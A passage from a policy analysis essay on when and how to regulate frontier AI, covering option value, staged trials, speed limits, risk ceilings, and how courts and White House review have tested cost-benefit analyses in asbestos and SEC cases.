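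The difference between 10 and 14 billion dollars is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Repealing an unneeded rule saves society eight years of costs, or 8 billion dollars. The rule proves unneeded half the time, so the information is worth 4 billion. A government that waits gets the same information but gives up two years of protection with a total expected net benefit of 2 billion, which leaves it with 12 billion.

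The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher first showed in 1974 that waiting for information has a value when a decision is irreversible, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*. The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying a decision "quasi-option value". In the example, a government can gain that value without delaying its decision because repeal is free.

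If repeal is free, the choice between starting now and waiting depends only on the ordinary break-even test for the first two years. The average probability is 1 percent, above the rule's threshold of 0.5 percent, so starting now is better. If the rule cost 3 billion dollars a year, the threshold would be 1.5 percent and waiting would be better. Waiting would yield 4 billion dollars, compared with 2 billion from adopting the rule now and repealing it if unneeded.

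### What a government cannot undo

Repealing a rule rarely undoes all of its costs, because developers cannot recover what they have already spent on compliance. If compliance required 4 billion dollars up front, starting now and waiting would both yield 10 billion, because a government that waits would impose that cost only half the time. Lost innovation can also outlast a rule, for example if a start-up closes and nobody else develops its product. If half of the rule's yearly cost continued after repeal, starting now would yield 12 billion, no more than waiting.

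Waiting has irreversible costs too. Developers cannot recall model files they have published, and a hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system cannot easily replace it. If two years of unregulated use meant that the rule cut the risk by a tenth instead of a fifth, waiting would yield only 4 billion dollars. The 1 trillion dollar loss from a catastrophe should already include any permanent damage.

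US guidance gives agencies little help in weighing these effects. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 suggested real options analysis, which values the ability to decide later, but mainly for exhaustible resources and endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* urged the White House budget office to encourage the method much more widely, so that agencies would have to consider how easily they could revoke a rule and what they would gain by postponing it.

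### Waiting or revising

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, uses this reasoning to argue against passing AI bills early. He writes that regulators hold an option and that a new rule uses up some of it. He thinks the public would still have plenty of protection during the wait, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, alongside consumer protection powers, product recalls and court cases. He acknowledges that this flexibility burdens companies, since they cannot tell which rules are coming.

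The argument for waiting is strongest for harms that courts can repair, such as discrimination in hiring. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for a $1 trillion loss. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But someone has to look for those risks, so this point favors adopting some reporting and testing rules now.

An option also has to be usable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, notes that the chance to decide later counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision left to make. Governments often fall short on the first two. The slow legislature in the table gets $9 billion instead of $12 billion, and a state could lose its right to act if Congress overrides its laws.

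Gibson and Tang instead treat regulation itself as the investment. A government adopts a rule and keeps the options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as evidence arrives. Because the harm from AI could be close to existential, they would err on the side of caution when designing the rule. Their approach resembles the strategy that yields 14 billion dollars in the table, but it requires the government to be willing to reopen its decisions. If the government had only a 50 percent chance of repealing an unneeded rule, the yield would fall to 12 billion dollars, the same as waiting.

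### Where the answer comes from

The example assumes that an answer arrives in two years with or without the rule. If it took five years, waiting would yield 7.5 billion dollars and starting now would yield 12.5 billion. When the answer arrives may also depend on the rule. If nobody learned anything until developers had to report their test results, a government that waited two years would start the same process later and gain 11 billion instead of 14 billion.

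Others think that regulators learn mostly by letting people use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, contrasts this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which harms become known over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. In his model, AI brings a benefit b in each period of full use. It may also cause damage d, which is larger than b, and wider use makes the damage more likely to become apparent.

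Suppose that b is 1, d is 3, and the planner gives the next period a weight δ of 0.9. If there were nothing to learn, full use would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 33 percent. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to:

(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b) = 1.9 / 3.9, or about 49 percent

Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoff formula gives a plus.

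If nobody can withdraw the technology later, the planner starts with partial use. With a 25 percent chance of harm, the best starting level falls from full use to 78 percent of full use. With a 35 percent chance, it rises from no use to 46 percent of full use. Under lab learning, people learn nothing extra from using the technology, so the prospect of learning is never a reason to speed up and can be a reason to delay.

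Gans had in mind harms that tend to appear as use spreads, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He also assumes that a period without visible harm is evidence that the risk is low. For a rare catastrophe, it is very weak evidence. Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. Two quiet years are 96 percent likely even if it is 2 percent, so they lower the chance that it is 2 percent only from 50 to 49 percent. Regulators would have to learn from tests and smaller incidents instead, because the first clear evidence from use could be the catastrophe itself.

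Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose learning in stages. A regulator first either lets everyone use a new system or requires a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. A larger trial is more likely to produce an answer but exposes more people to harm. In their model, the chance of an answer is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of users, κ is the number that guarantees an answer, and α is at most 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with κ/4 users has a 50 percent chance of producing an answer.

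They prefer this to taxes or liability because developers may be more optimistic than the public. A developer who is sure a model is harmless expects to pay no damages, so liability does not deter it from releasing the model. A tax set in advance could correct for that optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. Limited liability weakens deterrence further.

Financial regulators already run such trials, known as sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Sandboxes work only if withdrawing the product ends the harm, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume it does. That assumption is reasonable for a lending app but not for a model whose files are public or which has helped someone release a pathogen.

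Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that nobody can credibly estimate the losses from wrongly approving or wrongly blocking a general-purpose model, because such models have so many uses. This is a difficulty for sandboxes, which limit the losses from a mistake so that a regulator can watch before deciding. Regulators could still run trials for a single dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software.

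Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and the passage of time. They prove that the policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. This caps how far a developer may scale up its technology in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The cap produces the path the regulator would have chosen if the developer knows no more than the regulator, and society does at least as well if the developer learns something worrying and goes slower.

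The speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon midway, which matters for a government that cannot bind its successors. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce the cap, and that the developer has no rivals.

### Expiring rules, triggers and the capacity to use them

Legislators can also write the option into the rule. With an expiry date, they must act to keep a rule rather than to end it. In the ten-year example, keeping an unneeded rule for the last eight years wastes 8 billion dollars, while losing a needed one forfeits 24 billion. An expiry date is therefore worthwhile only if legislators would fail to repeal an unneeded rule more than three times as often as they would fail to renew a needed one. A delayed start also preserves some choice. Illinois does not require audits until 2028,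 so it could still drop them before developers bear most of the cost.

An if-then rule takes effect only when a specified event triggers it, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. Because legislators pass it in advance, it could avoid the two years of legislative delay in the example and raise the yield from 9 billion to 12 billion dollars. But if nothing triggered the rule in a quarter of dangerous cases, the yield would fall back to 9 billion.

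Triggers and definitions also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let agencies update such definitions, although they accept that agencies are less directly accountable to voters than legislators are.

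More broadly, they propose avoiding burdensome rules for now and building the government's ability to regulate well. They would start with reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing and better pay for experts. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can say how, and that governments will have to oversee it eventually. They also assume recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

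In the example, capacity that removed the two-year legislative delay would be worth 3 billion dollars. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on such capacity, which the example does not support. They say even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be justified, but in the example a 5 percent chance of removing the delay is worth only 150 million dollars. Their case is much stronger for larger disasters, since removing the delay would be worth 39 billion dollars if the loss were 10 trillion.

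Bullock (2026) concedes to libertarians that agencies might abuse new powers, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. To those who want strict rules now, he says more capacity is still better than the status quo. Neither reply settles when to use the powers. At an average probability of 1 percent, the illustrative rule already pays for itself, so a government that spent two years only building capacity would give up 2 billion dollars.

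### Monthly risk ceilings and development deadlines

Some proposals would slow frontier AI while researchers make it safer. They tend to promise both a risk ceiling, which limits the risk of catastrophe in each month, and a development deadline, which limits how many months any new capability can be delayed, so that a rival country cannot take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how much protection safety research provides.

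Gan's scenario again starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month example, which has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. He adds a risk ceiling equivalent to about 4.8 percent a month for the whole industry and a maximum delay of 12 months, so development can last 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if developers devote all their computing power to it, so the research would take at least 17.2 months. If it were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

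One policy that can work spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first 30 months.

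The regulator may have to choose between limiting the risk and fixing the dates. The ceiling limits the risk but lets the delay vary. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling alone would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as he assumes, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of computing power for safety and customers set the dates in advance but let the risk vary. If safety research achieved nothing, they would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer.

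Gan also compares pausing early with pausing late. A 12-month pause devoted to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if it comes at the start. Waiting helps only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. In a scenario where productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is after about nine months, but this reduces the probability of catastrophe only slightly, to 27 percent instead of 30. A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

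These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the model represents the rival country only as a deadline. A ceiling of this size gives little protection by itself, since a developer could stay just under it for 30 months and still run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. Enforcing the ceiling also raises the same measurement problem as risk thresholds.

Better evidence on safety research would make it possible to keep both promises with less loss to customers. If regulators could show that this research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, the smallest loss from a policy of this kind would be 4.1 percent of five years of services instead of 13 percent.

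## How courts and government reviewers test the numbers

An agency that adopts a rule has to defend its baseline and its estimate of harm against the rule's opponents. In the United States, White House officials review the analysis behind a major rule before the agency publishes the rule. Companies, unions and campaigners can then sue, and judges can strike the rule down if the agency reasoned badly. Judges have struck down chemical and financial rules over mistakes that an agency regulating AI could easily repeat.

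### The asbestos ban

In 1989 EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, and would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. Manufacturers sued under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit struck the ban down.

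Overall, the ban cost between 2.2 and 5.4 million dollars for each life saved. That average hid large differences between products.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost (million dollars) | Cost per life (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |

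The four products account for about 7 of the 202 lives saved and more than 40 percent of the cost. By subtraction, the rest of the ban cost less than 2 million dollars per life saved. EPA could have dropped these products and kept nearly all the benefit.

The judges objected most to EPA's choice of alternatives. The act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. EPA had compared a world with no further rules under the act to a world without asbestos manufacturing, and its five versions of the ban differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace limits would save, or at what cost.

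They also faulted the baseline because EPA had refused to compare the ban with a workplace that used the best controls already available. The court thought this refusal had "artificially inflated" the benefits. The same court made a similar objection 35 years later, when it struck down the methylene chloride rule because EPA had assumed without evidence that workers wore no protective equipment.

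EPA had discounted the costs but not the lives saved in some of its results. The judges rejected that method because discounting only one side of the comparison would skew the results. It would also make delay look better, since at a 3 percent rate, postponing a whole rule by 30 years would cut the apparent cost per life saved by more than half.

Even when EPA discounted lives, it discounted them from the year a worker breathed in the asbestos, although the diseases take 10 to 40 years to develop. At a 3 percent discount rate, a death 30 years after exposure should count for 41 percent as much as one in the year of exposure.

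EPA had also left lives saved after 2000 out of its count, then cited them as a reason to accept the high costs. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but they would not let an agency use them as a "trump card", especially when it had excluded them from the count by choosing a short period.

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to prevent. The judges thought EPA had done its best work there and were tempted to uphold that part of the rule. They rejected it partly because EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would cause more road deaths in cars designed for asbestos ones. They reasoned that deaths caused by a substitute count as much as deaths caused by asbestos.

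### Whether better figures would have saved the ban

Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defended the ruling as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation, because EPA had to weigh what society loses by giving up a product. EPA officials and environmental groups, however, told Congress that if EPA could not ban even asbestos under the court's standard, no agency could meet it.

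The legal historian Rachel Rothschild disputes this in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), using EPA's internal records. She blames officials who disliked putting a price on lives and left out many deaths they could have counted. A 1984 draft predicted that a ban would prevent 2,279 deaths, all among certain groups of workers. Rothschild adds the general public and other diseases, for a total of about 4,400. At $3.7 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $7.5 billion, compared with costs of $5.8 billion.

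Her cost figure of 5.8 billion dollars may be too high. EPA had estimated 1.9 billion, apparently at a 10 percent discount rate. If the costs fell evenly over 15 years, they would come to about 3 billion at 3 percent, and her case would be stronger. But at the 10 percent rate that the White House budget office favored, she finds benefits of only 1.4 billion, less than EPA's cost estimate, so the discount rate could still have defeated the ban.

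The baseline also changed while EPA waited. After the workplace safety agency OSHA tightened its asbestos limits, EPA's estimate of the deaths its ban would prevent fell to about 1,000. By the final rule in 1989, it had fallen to 202, partly because manufacturers had stopped using asbestos in several major products. Rothschild attributes much of the delay to the White House budget office, which wanted EPA to leave asbestos to OSHA. AI models change faster than building materials, so a frontier AI rule could lose or gain most of its estimated effect during a much shorter delay.

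EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of the act for the next 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test. It also barred EPA from considering costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though EPA must still consider them when choosing how to control the risk. In return, Republicans and the chemical industry won broader federal power to override state chemical rules. Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad bargain, because EPA still has to decide whose exposure to count and what protection to assume.

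Events since then partly support her. In 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of the main type of asbestos. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls this the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. It survived because no challenger had the right to sue, so the judges never tested EPA's figures. The methylene chloride rule, issued under the same amended act, failed over an assumption about the baseline.

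### Shareholder votes and share buybacks

The best-known court ruling on a financial regulation also depended largely on what would have happened without it. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule letting shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of a company's votes for three years put their own board candidates on the company's ballot papers. Business groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011).

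The SEC had suggested that boards might not spend much on opposing such candidates. The judges found no evidence for this, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had submitted figures from recent contests, ranging from $800,000 at a small company to $14 million at a large one. The SEC expected 45 ordinary companies a year to receive nominations. Multiplying these figures would have given a range of $36 million to $630 million a year, which is wide but more useful than no estimate.

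The SEC had also assumed frequent use of the rule when estimating benefits and infrequent use when estimating costs. An AI regulator would repeat this mistake if it assumed that many models were dangerous when estimating the harm prevented, but that few were dangerous when estimating the cost of tests.

A third error concerned state law, which already let shareholders nominate directors. The SEC attributed some costs, such as distracted managers, to those existing rights, but it did not reduce the benefits in the same way. It also did not estimate how many of the new contests would merely replace traditional ones. The judges called it illogical to ignore the costs a rule adds to existing ones. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be to leave out the cost of audits because Illinois already requires them, but still count the harm those audits prevent as a benefit of a federal rule.

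Critics thought the judges had overstepped. Brown (2012) pointed out that the SEC had published 80 pages of cost-benefit analysis and that the word "deference" appears nowhere in the opinion. According to Rothschild, the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner wrote that scholars agree courts went too far in both the SEC case and the asbestos case, though she counts the two among the few who see merit in the asbestos ruling.

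In March 2012 SEC staff issued guidance telling rule writers to describe the world without the rule as a baseline, compare reasonable alternatives, and either quantify the effects or explain why they could not. In *The Long Road Back* (2012), the law professor Jill Fisch doubted that more economic analysis would cure the SEC's real weaknesses, which she traced to how it makes decisions. The economist Jerry Ellig later scored the agency's analyses from before and after the guidance and found that they had improved. Court pressure therefore seems to have improved the SEC's analyses, whereas it led EPA to stop trying.

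The SEC still lost cases after it improved its analysis. In 2023 it required companies to publish daily figures on purchases of their own shares and to explain their reasons, but said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects. The Fifth Circuit ruled that October that the SEC had failed to respond to suggestions for measuring them and had not shown that improper buybacks were a real problem. The judges gave the agency 30 days to repair the analysis, and when it could not, they struck down the rule in December.

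John Coates warned that nobody can yet measure the effects of financial rules reliably, and Posner and Weyl answered that a rough public estimate is better than a hidden one. Judges have split similarly. In 2013, when fund managers complained that regulators had not put a figure on the crises a reporting rule might prevent, the D.C. Circuit replied that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable".

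The law professor Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House regulatory office, takes a position between the two. He imagines a rule that costs 600 million dollars a year and makes a financial crisis less likely by an unknown amount. He thinks the agency should publish a break-even calculation, but that judges should not strike down the rule for lacking one. If a crisis costs 1 to 2 trillion dollars, the range Posner and Weyl favored, the rule would break even if it cut the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points.

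### Review in the White House

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which carries out the White House review, also collects objections from other departments. It rarely blocks a rule, and its staff more often negotiate changes. Susan Dudley, another former head of the office, reports that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of the rules they submit and that OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent.

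For decades, independent agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission did not have to submit their rules for White House review. President Trump ordered them to do so in February 2025, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Congress could once have exempted an AI regulator from this review by making it an independent commission, but under the order such a commission would probably have to submit its rules too.

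Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's cost. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* tells agencies to count only costs and cost savings, treat both as permanent unless they have a good reason not to, and discount them at 7 percent. Under this method, a new rule that costs $200 million a year has a present cost of about $2.9 billion. Postponing an existing rule with the same annual cost for one year saves $200 million once, which is equivalent to saving $14 million a year forever.

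The illustrative AI rule, which costs 1 billion dollars a year, would enter this account as a cost of 14.3 billion, whether the yearly probability of the trillion-dollar catastrophe was zero or 5 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, repealing the rule would leave society 1 billion dollars a year worse off, but the repeal would appear in OIRA's account as a saving of 1 billion a year. The agency could use that saving to offset the cost of another rule.

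The main problem for the AI rule is that the account leaves out benefits, not that it uses a 7 percent rate. OIRA argues that the rate favors neither costs nor savings, since either can come first, and that seems right. Leaving out benefits is worse for a rule that prevents a catastrophe than for most rules, because the public sees nothing when it works. People notice when repealing a clean-water rule makes them ill, but repealing an AI rule would look like a pure saving in every year until the disaster.

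Supporters of cost-only accounting can answer that agencies still analyze benefits separately under Executive Order 12866, and that a cost budget pushes them to find the cheapest way to reach a goal. Cost-only accounting may also have little effect in practice. A similar order in President Trump's first administration called for two repeals for each new rule. When the Government Accountability Office examined nine deregulatory actions from that period, it found that eight would probably have happened anyway.

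The 2025 order also exempts rules that concern national security. An agency could argue that a rule against AI-assisted weapons qualifies, which gives it a reason to write a narrow rule about weapons instead of a broad one about accidents.

An agency must also defend its reasoning when it removes a rule. EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the agency's 2024 limit on soot, arguing in part that its previous leaders had not considered the cost to businesses. The judges refused in June 2026 and left the limit in place for now, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. If a later president wanted to drop a federal frontier AI rule, the responsible agency would probably have to write a formal repeal, with a baseline that challengers could attack.

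### Whether review could stop a frontier AI rule

In 2024 a researcher concluded that cost-benefit requirements probably would not block US rules on frontier AI, because tests of the analysis are usually weak. Of 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018, only 37 had figures for at least some costs and some benefits. An administrative lawyer told the researcher that the analysis had almost always been an afterthought in the two departments where the lawyer had worked. Published work on OIRA also suggests that the office tends to give way when a president wants something.

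Courts strike down about 30 percent of challenged rules, but they decide most cases on procedure or the agency's legal powers. Few judges examine the figures closely. When they do, an agency usually wins if it explains each of its choices, even the disputed ones.

The researcher acknowledged that many conclusions relied on two to four sources or interviews, and that nobody knew which agency would write the rule or how good its economists would be. The researcher also noted that some judges might ignore precedent and study the figures closely, and that a new president might change OIRA's role.

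The last two doubts now look more serious. The Fifth Circuit's rulings on buybacks and methylene chloride show judges examining an agency's evidence in detail, and many challengers can sue there. Cost-only accounting and review of independent agencies both began in 2025. The main conclusion may still hold for a rule that the White House wants, since OIRA works for the president. The White House now prefers voluntary commitments, so a federal rule would more likely fail for lack of support than because of flaws in its analysis.

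Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. This affects the baseline, because a rule's effect depends on what the statute already required. If a statute requires "adequate" safety testing and an agency spells out what that involves, a judge who reads the statute broadly may find that the rule adds little, while one who reads it narrowly may find that the agency had no power to adopt the rule.

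Courts still defer to agencies on facts and forecasts after *Loper Bright*. In a 2025 case about the environmental review of a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and depth of its analysis. A clear statute therefore protects an AI rule more than a longer impact analysis would. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a licensing rule for chips or model weights could survive even with a very weak analysis.

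### The most exposed parts of an AI baseline

| Part of the analysis | Ruling that shows the risk | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work that developers already do | Methylene chloride, 2026 | Use auditors' and evaluators' records of actual practice |
| Duties under existing state laws | Board elections, 2011 | Remove their costs and their benefits together |
| Options between no rule and the strictest rule | Asbestos, 1991 | Estimate disclosure, audits and limits on release separately |
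| What users would switch to | Asbestos, 1991 | Forecast the use of open models with weaker safeguards |
| Evidence that the harm is real | Buybacks, 2023 | Cite tests and incidents for each step towards the harm |

The assumption about how much safety work developers already do is probably the most open to challenge. Developers hold the records and could show a court that they already run tests the agency assumed were missing. If the agency simply accepted developers' published promises, supporters of stricter rules could sue.

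The probability of a catastrophe may be less open to legal challenge than it seems, because nobody can measure it and judges have accepted that some effects cannot be quantified. But the asbestos ruling suggests that an agency cannot simply describe the catastrophe and declare that it outweighs any cost. Judges can check a break-even probability, particularly if the agency compares it with several published estimates and explains which it finds credible.

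Updating a baseline during a rulemaking keeps it accurate but can expose the rule to legal challenge. In the asbestos case, EPA estimated some workers' exposure from similar activities but announced this method only after its hearings had closed. The judges treated that as a reason to reject the rule, because outsiders had been unable to challenge the estimates. An AI agency that revises its forecast every six months and takes 18 months to finish a rule would update the forecast three times after publishing its proposal. Challengers could call the analysis out of date if the agency kept the old forecast, or object that they never saw the new one if it switched. The agency could publish its method and update dates with the proposal, and reopen comments for a few weeks whenever an update changes whether the rule passes the cost-benefit test.
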